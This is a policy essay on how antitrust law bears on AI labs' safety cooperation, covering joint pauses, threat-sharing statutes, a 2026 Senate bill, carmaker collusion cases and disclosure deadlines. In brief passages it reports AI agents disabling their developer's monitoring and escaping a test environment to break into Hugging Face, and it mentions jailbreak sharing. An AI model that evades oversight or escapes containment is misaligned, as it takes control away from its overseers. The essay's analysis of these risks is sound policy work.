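If three labs each have a model that can find serious software flaws, they might agree not to release them for 90 days while hospitals and banks repair their systems. This is the riskiest of the four cases because an agreement to keep a product off the market restricts output, and courts ordinarily condemn such agreements under the per se rule.

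The labs would argue that the delay protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978 from a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society said that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court answered that the Sherman Act does not let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. The labs would do better to argue that courts should not apply the per se rule because they have no experience of such agreements. Courts have accepted versions of this argument, especially where a product cannot exist unless competitors cooperate, as when the teams in a sports league agree on rules. AI models can exist without a joint delay, so the analogy is weak.

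Felstead's survey applies the law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers would pause work on a model that failed tests for dangerous abilities, and others would pause similar work until the danger was under control. The legal risk depends on how the pause comes about:

- If each lab decides alone, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If the labs sign a contract to pause, they risk per se condemnation.
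- If each lab promises the same outside auditor that it will pause when anyone's model fails, the result still looks like a joint restriction. An independent auditor applying objective tests would improve the labs' chances of being judged under the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, the labs do not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

Encouragement from officials would not give the same protection as a legal requirement. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that government officials had known about and gone along with it. This matters for the government's early access to new models under the June 2026 executive order. Just Security points out that several companies might want to allow more than the order's 30 days but fear losing ground if they do so alone. An agreement among them to wait longer would go beyond what the government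 had ordered.

OpenAI's charter illustrates how the law distinguishes a company's own decisions from agreements with rivals. It promises that if a responsible rival comes close to building AI with human-level general abilities first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own. Assisting presumably needs the rival's consent, and Felstead argues that the resulting arrangement might then count as an agreement to restrict output.

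### Official guidance since 2014

Companies once had the same antitrust worries about sharing information on computer attacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC noted that lawyers had been warning some companies against sharing threat information with competitors. The agencies stated that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", because this information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning would apply to information about most jailbreaks, but the statement was not about AI and did not bind private plaintiffs.

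Congress gave companies firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules. The Act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or the exchange of customer lists or information about future competitive plans.

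The Act fits some AI risks much better than others. It defines a threat by its effect on the security of an information system or the data in it. If a criminal steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), companies can clearly share information about the break-in. Coverage is less clear if somebody persuades a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, because the developer's computers are working normally and nobody has stolen any data. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that labs' research could fall within the Act, but recommends that Congress say so explicitly.

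In early December 2026 the 2015 Act was in force only under a stopgap that ran until 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. On 8 December House members introduced a spending bill that would extend the Act until 19 March. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, adds that the Act has lapsed a handful of times in two years.

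The agencies now offer less general guidance. In 2000 they issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements they would presume lawful. One zone covered companies that together held no more than 20% of a market, and another covered research where at least three independent rival efforts remained. Felstead thinks neither would have been much use to the leading AI labs, which are too few and too large. But the guidelines also explained how officials reasoned, and the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. In 2023 they had withdrawn older statements on health care, which lawyers in other industries had used as a rule of thumb. Those statements protected exchanges run by a third party, with data more than three months old from at least five providers, but information about a jailbreak would often be useless after three months.

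In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what new guidelines should contain, and mentioned data sharing as a possible subject. Comments were due by 24 April. Several organisations, including the policy research institute RAND, asked for guidance on AI security. In the same month the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. By August the agencies had issued nothing on AI, and antitrust specialists were still asking for guidance in November.

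On 8 July 2026 the Justice Department revived its business review programme, inactive since 2021, under which a company can request a letter stating whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice*, an article by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the department issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021 and generally took three to six months over each. It may now take longer because it has fewer staff. A letter describes only what the department currently intends, and courts and private plaintiffs can ignore it.

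Six months is a reasonable time to review a whole information-sharing channel, though too long for a question about one jailbreak. The Forum spent about a year preparing its agreement, so a review could have run at the same time if the programme had been open. The department can also move faster in an emergency. In March 2020, it and the FTC promised to answer questions about Covid-19 health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

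The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the oldest of these protections, dates from 1984 and took its present name in 1993. It requires courts to judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason. Members who notify the antitrust agencies also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Joint work on testing methods would probably qualify. The Act does not protect agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so it would not cover an agreement to delay a release. It also generally does not cover exchanges about prices, costs or sales.

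Just Security argues that the formal contracts this Act requires rarely suit fast-moving collaboration between researchers. That is a good objection to using the Act for a phone call between two engineers, but a weaker one for the Forum, whose members already have a signed agreement. Filing would make their names and general aims public, but not the warnings they exchange.

### The bill of July 2026

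On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill to protect cooperation on AI risks. The bill covers six kinds of risk. The examples in the table do not come from the bill.

| Risk the bill covers | Something that would probably count |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or organisations they control, steal, distil, weaponise or develop AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A Chinese developer copies an American model through thousands of false accounts |
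| AI substantially helps with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons | A jailbreak gets a model to give working instructions for a nerve agent |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes people to lose control of it, with serious effects on security, health or safety | An agent shuts down part of a power grid |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or switch it off | Agents disable their developer's monitoring, as OpenAI's did in October |
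| AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | A model trains a successor that escapes its developer's control |
| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries | A flaw lets a foreign intelligence service copy a model's weights |

The list includes loss of control, so it covers more than a law about hackers would. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from the environment meant to contain them, and a warning about that would probably qualify. A warning that an agent had deleted a customer's files by mistake probably would not. A warning about a method for making sexual images of real people, or about an American rival's copying, probably would not qualify either, unless the method or the copying also created one of the listed dangers. Companies could still share these warnings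 under existing law.

The bill protects companies that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with it, though an "insubstantial part" of the action may serve other purposes. A recipient must use the information only for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. The Forum's agreement already limits what members may do with shared information, but outsiders cannot tell whether it requires such controls.

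Under the bill, companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI if their only purpose is to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to give the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to wait for a reply, so they could begin the delay the same day. The bill sets no limit on how long the delay may last and does not require notice to the FTC. The notice would be confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests.

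If someone sues, the companies have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. This protects the public against a cartel that calls itself a safety project, but a company might have to go through much of a lawsuit, including handing over its internal emails, before the protection helped it. The 2015 Act's instruction to dismiss lawsuits promptly is more reassuring to companies' lawyers. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, even if the companies had meant well.

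*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the sponsors' one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, slightly overstates the bill's safeguards. It lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as still illegal, but in the bill this list restricts only the part on sharing information and assistance, not the part on joint delays. The requirement of an exclusive safety purpose would still catch most abuses, since labs can postpone a release without fixing prices. It would be harder to apply to labs that limited a risky model to different groups of customers and happened to divide the market between them. The summary also promises notice "before any coordinated action", but the bill calls for notice only before a delay or other limit.

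The bill's list is also shorter than the 2015 Act's, omitting customer lists and information about future competitive plans. Sharing either under the bill would still require a genuine security purpose. The omission makes sense for the harder cases, because a warning about suspicious accounts names customers and a test result from an unreleased model reveals something about a company's plans. But it also means that more depends on how a judge interprets the companies' motives.

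Under the bill, labs could exchange unreleased results about weapons risks with much more confidence, and could agree on a joint delay that today might be illegal per se. They could also warn one another about accounts linked to Chinese copying. It is less certain that they could agree to block those accounts together, because the bill's part on sharing still forbids boycotts. The labs might instead describe the block as a limit on the use of AI and notify the Justice Department first. The bill would not protect them in Europe.

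The U.S. House companion bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), has eight cosponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. There is no public sign that either chamber has passed the stand-alone bill. If it is not law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

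### Is the law the real obstacle?

Lawyers have reason to be cautious even when their client would probably win. Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation would survive a challenge, but that the cost of an investigation can still deter companies. Lawyers who approve a phone call between engineers may have to explain an investigation to the board, but they seldom get the blame if their refusal stops a warning from arriving. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted that without guidance the labs' lawyers would be "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees". Anthropic asked regulators for guidance the same year. The 2014 statement shows that similar fears had already discouraged companies from sharing cybersecurity information, although doing so was probably legal.

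Others think companies exaggerate the problem. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

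In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned against letting judges weigh safety against lost competition, citing the 1978 ruling on the engineers. Their answers mainly concern the riskiest kind of cooperation, so an expert who would refuse an exemption for joint delays might not object to companies sharing jailbreaks.

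The companies' behaviour is better evidence than either side's arguments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their agreement in March 2025, three months after the agencies withdrew the collaboration guidelines. Legal uncertainty therefore did not stop them from setting up a channel for sharing information about jailbreaks, although it may have made the channel narrower and slower.

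Distillation and accidents are the most useful subjects for telling legal fear apart from other motives for withholding information. The Forum's caution over distillation suggests that the law was a real constraint there. The root cause of an agent's escape from a test environment, by contrast, is technical and reveals little about prices or plans, so sharing it carries about as little antitrust risk as sharing a jailbreak. But no member is known to have told the others about its own accident through the Forum. If members have in fact kept quiet, embarrassment and rivalry explain it better than the Sherman Act does.

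Protection from lawsuits alone does not make people share. The government's automated programme for sharing information about cyber threats lost more than half its participants while the 2015 Act was in force. The programme had other problems, so its decline is only a reason not to expect too much from the new bill. The law is probably a serious obstacle to joint delays and joint blocking, a moderate obstacle to sharing unreleased test results, and little reason to withhold a jailbreak or the cause of an accident.

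The companies could now test this by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter on the exchange of test results. The department publishes these requests and its answers. A favourable letter would remove much of the legal excuse for not sharing them, at least with regard to federal prosecutors. A refusal would give Congress better evidence of a problem than anonymous remarks about cautious lawyers.

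## When does safety cooperation become collusion?

Antitrust authorities in the United States and Europe have accused carmakers of using technical cooperation on cleaner exhaust to avoid competing with one another. Like most AI safety meetings, the carmakers' meetings had a stated purpose that the public would have welcomed. In both cases it is fairly clear when the talks went wrong and how outsiders found out.

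### How American carmakers held back pollution controls

By the early 1950s scientists had traced much of Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust. In 1955 the American carmakers, working through their trade association, agreed to let one another use their patents on pollution controls free of charge. Although the agreement looked like generous information sharing, it gave the companies little reason to hurry, because any solution would soon be available to all of them and the company that found it would gain no lead over its rivals.

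In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls, to install new equipment only on an agreed date, and to limit publicity about each company's research. According to the complaint, the carmakers knew in 1961 that they could fit 1962 cars nationwide with a device to reduce engine fumes, but agreed to wait another year everywhere except California.

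Events in California then showed how much the carmakers had been holding back. State law made exhaust controls compulsory once California had approved at least two devices, and the carmakers had allegedly agreed to try to delay this until the 1967 models. In June 1964 the state approved four devices, all made by companies outside the car industry. The carmakers soon announced that they could fit their own controls to their 1966 models.

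Officials in Los Angeles County had been suspicious for years, and in 1965 the county asked the Justice Department to investigate. A grand jury collected documents and testimony from the companies. In the autumn of 1969, the carmakers settled before trial without admitting wrongdoing. They agreed to stop restraining one another's work, to license the shared patents to anyone for free, and to stop giving regulators joint statements on emission standards unless the regulator allowed it.

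Regulators have to rely on companies to tell them what is technically possible. If every company gives the same answer, a regulator cannot tell whether one of them could do better. AI developers could put a government in the same position if they agreed among themselves on how reliable a safeguard could reasonably be.

### How German carmakers limited exhaust cleaning

Diesel cars can remove most of the nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by spraying in a urea solution called AdBlue, carried in a separate tank. Using more AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss this technology.

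Much of what the carmakers discussed was lawful. The European Commission had no objection to a standard shape for the AdBlue tank's opening, quality standards for AdBlue, or jointly developed software to control the dose. But the companies also agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use. The Commission found that, as a result, each company knew from 2009 to 2014 that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology would have allowed it.

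In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to reduce emissions beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had told the Commission about the arrangement. All three companies admitted taking part. Officials had found no sign that the carmakers coordinated over the illegal software that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests.

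In both cases the discussions moved from how a technology worked to how much of it each company would use, or when. The same could happen at an AI workshop. Researchers from several labs might start with a useful comparison of methods for stopping a model from helping to make a pathogen, then agree on a failure rate that none of them will try to improve on. They would not need to mention prices. An engineer might even see the agreed rate as a sensible technical standard, since AI developers do need some agreement about what counts as good enough.

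The law treats an agreement on a minimum safety standard very differently from an agreement not to exceed it. Labs may agree that every model should pass a certain test, as long as each lab remains free to exceed that standard and to tell customers when it does.

### The private talks and the September essay

AI labs' cooperation drew antitrust officials' attention several months before the labs' leaders publicly backed a slowdown in September 2026. In April 2026, after reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were sharing information about model copying, a journalist asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about the arrangement. Assefi declined to judge it but said the division monitored such matters, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He was open to "creative solutions" as long as the division could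 still act against unlawful collaboration.

In June, Anthropic published an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The July staff statement on pacing AI progress, which Amodei signed, drew similar criticism. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, noted complaints that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves.

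Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were privately discussing an industry standards body, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* later revealed. The talks had begun before Amodei publicly argued for cooperation on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up, and wanted them to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support the same day.

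Amodei expected trouble with antitrust law. In his essay, he suggested that the government could mediate between the labs, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption to start giving the public more confidence in AI safety.

### The answer from Washington

Three days after the essay, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson spoke about such requests at Georgetown University. Ferguson gave a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson thought companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption deserved deep suspicion. In Ferguson's view, the regulations would create "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The leading companies could then cooperate with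 little fear of new competitors or antitrust cases.

This worry is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on the details. A rule that applied only to the few most capable models would barely affect a start-up building a customer service tool. A waiver for conversations about test methods would not allow companies to agree on release dates. Ferguson did not say which combination of rule and waiver would be acceptable.

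The companies may also have asked for more than Amodei's essay did. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A "moat" is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable business. A waiver for conversations would have let labs share safety information, whereas an exemption for a slowdown would let them decide together how fast their products improve. The administration could sensibly refuse the exemption and grant the waiver.

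Members of Congress also opposed the request. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which such powerful companies should receive an exemption. Critics on the left objected too. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse" but accepted that the labs needed some structure for talking about safety until the federal government acted.

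The antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November raised concerns about an antitrust exemption for safety cooperation. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that new technology would soon make an exemption written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can amend their guidance more easily. A third thought the leading developers had already shown that they do not act in the public interest, and preferred regulation that applies before a model is released.

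### The lawsuit over the slowdown

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the four as users in Florida and California.

According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint treats the essay of 12 September and the other leaders' replies as the main part of an agreement to slow down. It traces the coordination to the July staff statement, which mentioned the competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. The subscribers argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less than they would be under free competition.

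The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object only to companies replacing individual responsibility with a joint decision. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, takes the dangers of AI as seriously as the defendants do, and fears that AI will escape human control if profit-seeking companies set safety rules through private agreements.

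When Huamani's article appeared, none of the companies had responded to a request for comment. The most obvious defence is that no agreement existed. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege facts suggesting an agreement, because rivals often do the same thing independently. Publicly supporting an essay is closer to agreeing than copying a rival is, but the essay's supporters did not promise to slow down by a specific amount or on a specific date. Amodei had also asked for legal permission, which suggests that the companies had not yet made a deal. The subscribers could reply that Amodei asked because a deal would be illegal, and that Altman saw no need to wait.

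Customers who sued would also have to show a loss. This would be harder than in a price-fixing case, where customers can at least show what they paid, because they would have to compare the product they received with a better one that nobody built.

The private talks about a standards body could matter more than the public essay. If the case survives an early attempt to dismiss it, the subscribers could demand emails and notes from those talks. Meeting in private proves nothing by itself, and a standards body is a legitimate subject. But notes showing that three labs discussed how quickly to train their next models would be much stronger evidence than messages on social media. SpaceXAI is not among the companies reported to have joined the talks, so those notes might not help the case against it. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is not a defendant, although three of the four companies belong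 to it.

By early December, there was no public sign of a ruling.

Anthropic has meanwhile acted alone, which the subscribers say the law allows. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and set out principles for legislation. Because Anthropic acted alone, rivals can use the delay to catch up.

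### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis proposed in July that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the money needed to attract skilled staff and pay for large-scale testing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

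The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join, and FINRA can fine or expel those that break its rules. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of those rules and can overturn FINRA's penalties.

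The AI version would lack that oversight. Citing The Information, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted a federally supervised body, but changed course after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies were considering well-known people to run it and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not said what it could do to a company that broke its standards, and by early December they had not publicly launched it.

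The comparison with FINRA is misleading if it leaves out the SEC, which oversees FINRA. Self-regulation in finance has been most vulnerable to antitrust law where no agency could check it. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms without telling the firms why. The Court accepted that an exchange has to police its members, but held that it could not shut firms out without giving them notice and a hearing.

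Government attention increased slightly on 29 September, when the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to examine the auditors' findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump planned to appoint about ten people to oversee the arrangement. The accord is voluntary, though it leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law.

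If the Standards Authority certifies auditors, companies could fund the body that decides who is qualified to audit them. That would be a conflict of interest and could also give the Authority power over auditors' livelihoods. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Lina Khan called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act. Nuclear power is a counterexample, but its industry body works alongside a government agency that can close a plant.

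### Four ways cooperation can do harm

People use "collusion" for several different complaints about AI labs, and most of them do not apply to a private warning about a jailbreak.

| Harm | Who loses | From sharing warnings alone? | From joint action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted output | Customers, who get fewer or later products | Only if warnings reveal business plans | Yes, if companies agree to delay or limit models |
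| Rules that burden small rivals | Smaller developers | No | Yes, through joint standards or lobbying |
| Exclusion from safety information | Outside developers and their users | Yes, if membership is closed | Yes, if standards rely on material that only members see |
| Commercial defence presented as safety | Rivals and customers who lose access | Sometimes, if companies choose subjects for profit | Yes, especially if companies block accounts together |

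Normally, only joint action restricts output. A lab that learns of a jailbreak still has every reason to release its next model as soon as the model is ready. The German case is an exception, because the carmakers could learn how hard their rivals would compete just by exchanging information about tank sizes and refill ranges. For AI labs, the equivalent would be sharing how much safety testing each plans to do before a release, or how many dangerous answers each would tolerate.

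Rules burden small companies more than large ones because many compliance costs do not shrink with the company. Suppose testing a model to the required standard costs $10 million. A lab with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the test, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

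Companies may lobby jointly for a rule that suits them, so this harm is often lawful. They have less legal protection when they write the standard themselves. In 1980 the American body that publishes the main electrical safety code was about to vote on allowing plastic tubing for wires in buildings. Makers of the rival steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the organisation and vote against the proposal, which narrowly lost. Their safety objections to plastic may have been partly sincere, but in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that they could be liable under antitrust law.

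A properly run private channel is most likely to do harm by excluding other developers from safety information. If the six members of the FMF exchange a collection of jailbreaks, their customers benefit and no products are delayed, but a company such as Cohere has to find the same flaws itself and may look careless when someone attacks its model. Sending finished warnings to a wider list of developers would prevent much of this harm with little extra effort.

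Distillation is the hardest subject to classify as safety or business. One test of a lab's motive is whether it would take the same measure against someone who was not a competitor. Criminals who use thousands of false accounts to probe a model for weaknesses threaten safety but sell no rival product. A lab that warns others about distillation but not about such criminals is probably protecting its business. The same goes for a lab that treats an American start-up's modest use of its outputs as a security emergency.

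A warning can be true and useful even if a company shares it for commercial reasons. If carmakers had competed on clean exhaust for selfish reasons, the air would still have been better. The danger is that members will use the forum's time and its reputation for safety to pursue the subjects most profitable to them.

### The case that racing is the greater danger

Antitrust law assumes that customers do better when companies compete hard. Supporters of a slowdown think frontier AI is an exception, because competition may push every company to release systems before anyone knows how to control them.

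*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why good intentions are unlikely to be enough. Every lab may believe it is more careful than its rivals, and so conclude that the world is safer if it stays ahead. If one lab pauses, another becomes the leader and the danger remains. Anthropic adds that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months, and no lab did. Felstead thinks this is because none could be confident the others would follow.

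Competition for customers rewards safety only weakly, because a person who buys a subscription bears very little of the risk that the model will help someone attack a power station. This gives AI labs a better argument for cooperation than the carmakers had. The carmakers agreed to provide less of a public benefit, cleaner air, whereas labs that agreed to slow down would be limiting the source of the danger.

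A slowdown might also suit the labs for reasons other than safety. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, and a company whose current product sells well might gladly postpone the next one if its rivals did the same. Smaller developers might find it harder to catch up if the rules applied to them too. Because an agreement could both reduce a real risk and raise profits, outsiders would find it hard to judge whether it had gone on longer than safety required.

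The features that would make a slowdown work would also help a cartel. Felstead points out that labs would need firm commitments, notice of failed tests, checks on one another and penalties for cheating. In court, these features would establish that the labs had an agreement and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be easier to defend, but labs would have no good reason to trust it.

The danger of racing is therefore a strong reason for someone to have the power to impose a pause, but a much weaker reason to let the labs set its terms themselves. Felstead also wants a narrow mechanism, with conditions that keep it from covering ordinary collusion, rather than a general exemption. A law ordering every leading developer to pause would bind even companies that refused to join a private agreement, though not those beyond the country's reach.

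### Safeguards and their weak points

Government observers could reassure competitors and the public that a meeting had stayed on its subject. Amodei similarly suggested government mediation, although the essay would not require officials to take part if they issued a waiver. Other governments could help with the technical work. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers to work with companies on good practice that might later inform formal standards, without imposing requirements.

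Observers are useful only if they can recognise a restraint on competition when it is described in technical language. California's officials dealt with the carmakers for years, but they learned what the industry could do only from devices made by outside companies. An official at an AI meeting would need to understand why a seemingly dull discussion of acceptable failure rates might matter.

Written records would help settle later disputes about what the labs agreed. A forum could publish its agendas, keep full, confidential minutes and give them to antitrust officials on request. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that some engineers would say less if a record were kept. This should be a small problem for technical exchanges, because someone explaining a jailbreak wants the details written down anyway. It would be a bigger problem for a dinner under the Chatham House Rule, where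 the lack of a record is part of the attraction.

Open membership would answer Gomez's complaint, though a group can abuse an open body too, as the vote on plastic tubing showed. A standards body could admit any qualified developer but limit how many votes a company and its allies may cast. Customers, independent researchers and smaller developers could also hold seats. A channel for sharing jailbreaks does not need open membership if outside developers receive the finished warnings.

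Independent lawyers are a common precaution at trade association meetings. A lawyer can check the agenda, attend the discussion and stop it if somebody mentions a release date. A lawyer may hesitate to interrupt the chief executive of the forum's largest member if the members can dismiss the lawyer at will, so it would help if an outside board made the appointment. Lawyers can also be too cautious. The FMF would benefit from one who answered questions within hours, because a warning about a working jailbreak is too urgent to wait for a committee's review.

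Some of the Chamber's experts also wanted prompt answers from the government, through business review letters from the Justice Department or advisory opinions from the FTC. Even a short list of approved subjects would be valuable, because engineers could follow it without a lawyer present. The European Commission did something similar for the German carmakers when it named the kinds of cooperation it did not object to.

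Any exemption should also leave companies with a reason to report a cartel they belong to. Daimler exposed the German arrangement because the first company to report a cartel can escape the fine. American law offers comparable protection from prosecution. If Congress gave AI labs a broad exemption for whatever they described as safety work, a lab that saw the talks turning into a cartel would face no penalty and so would lose this reason to report it.

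## What does secrecy cost the public, and what does it protect?

A closed-door forum can comply with antitrust law and still keep information from people who need it. Some of that secrecy is justified, because a working jailbreak can do damage once it becomes known, but some only spares a company embarrassment. Members have an interest in treating both kinds of secrecy alike, so it helps to ask what harm publishing each kind of information would do, and when that harm would end.

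### How computer security puts a deadline on secrecy

People who found flaws in software used to disagree over whether to publish them at once, so that users could protect themselves, or to tell only the maker, who might then take years to fix them. Many now practise coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, sets a date, and publishes the details on that date even if the maker has not fixed the flaw.

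The usual wait before publishing a flaw is about six weeks to four months. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, whose platform takes in reports for the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, normally waits 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, gives the maker 90 days to repair the flaw, then allows users another 30 to install the repair if the maker meets that deadline. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from independent researchers, waits 120 days. In 2025 Project Zero began to announce, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product has it and when the deadline expires, without explaining how the flaw works.

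Anthropic did roughly this when it warned competitors about many-shot jailbreaking and later published the method. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has not described any date for publishing the jailbreaks its members exchange. A date would be useful because members have no known duty to act on a warning.

The disclosure periods used for software do not suit AI models exactly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can often block a jailbreak within days, without waiting for users to install anything, so 90 days may be too long. But nobody can repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so the danger from those lasts as long as people use them. A jailbreak may also work on many companies' models, so publishing it is reasonably safe only once every affected developer has received a warning, including those outside the FMF.

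### Which secrets are dangerous, and for how long

| Information | Harm from publishing it | How long the danger lasts | What a forum could publish meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unpatched flaw | Attackers use it before the repair | Days to months; indefinitely for downloaded models | That a flaw exists, how serious it is, and the deadline |
| A biological-risk dataset | Readers learn dangerous methods; developers train on the test | Years, and the danger may grow | Its size and subjects, and models' overall scores |
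| A threat actor's identity | The attacker changes accounts, or an innocent person gets the blame | Until companies have closed the accounts and any investigation is over | The attacker's methods |
| An embarrassing accident | Usually little, after the repair of any flaw it exposed | Days or weeks | What happened, then the root cause |

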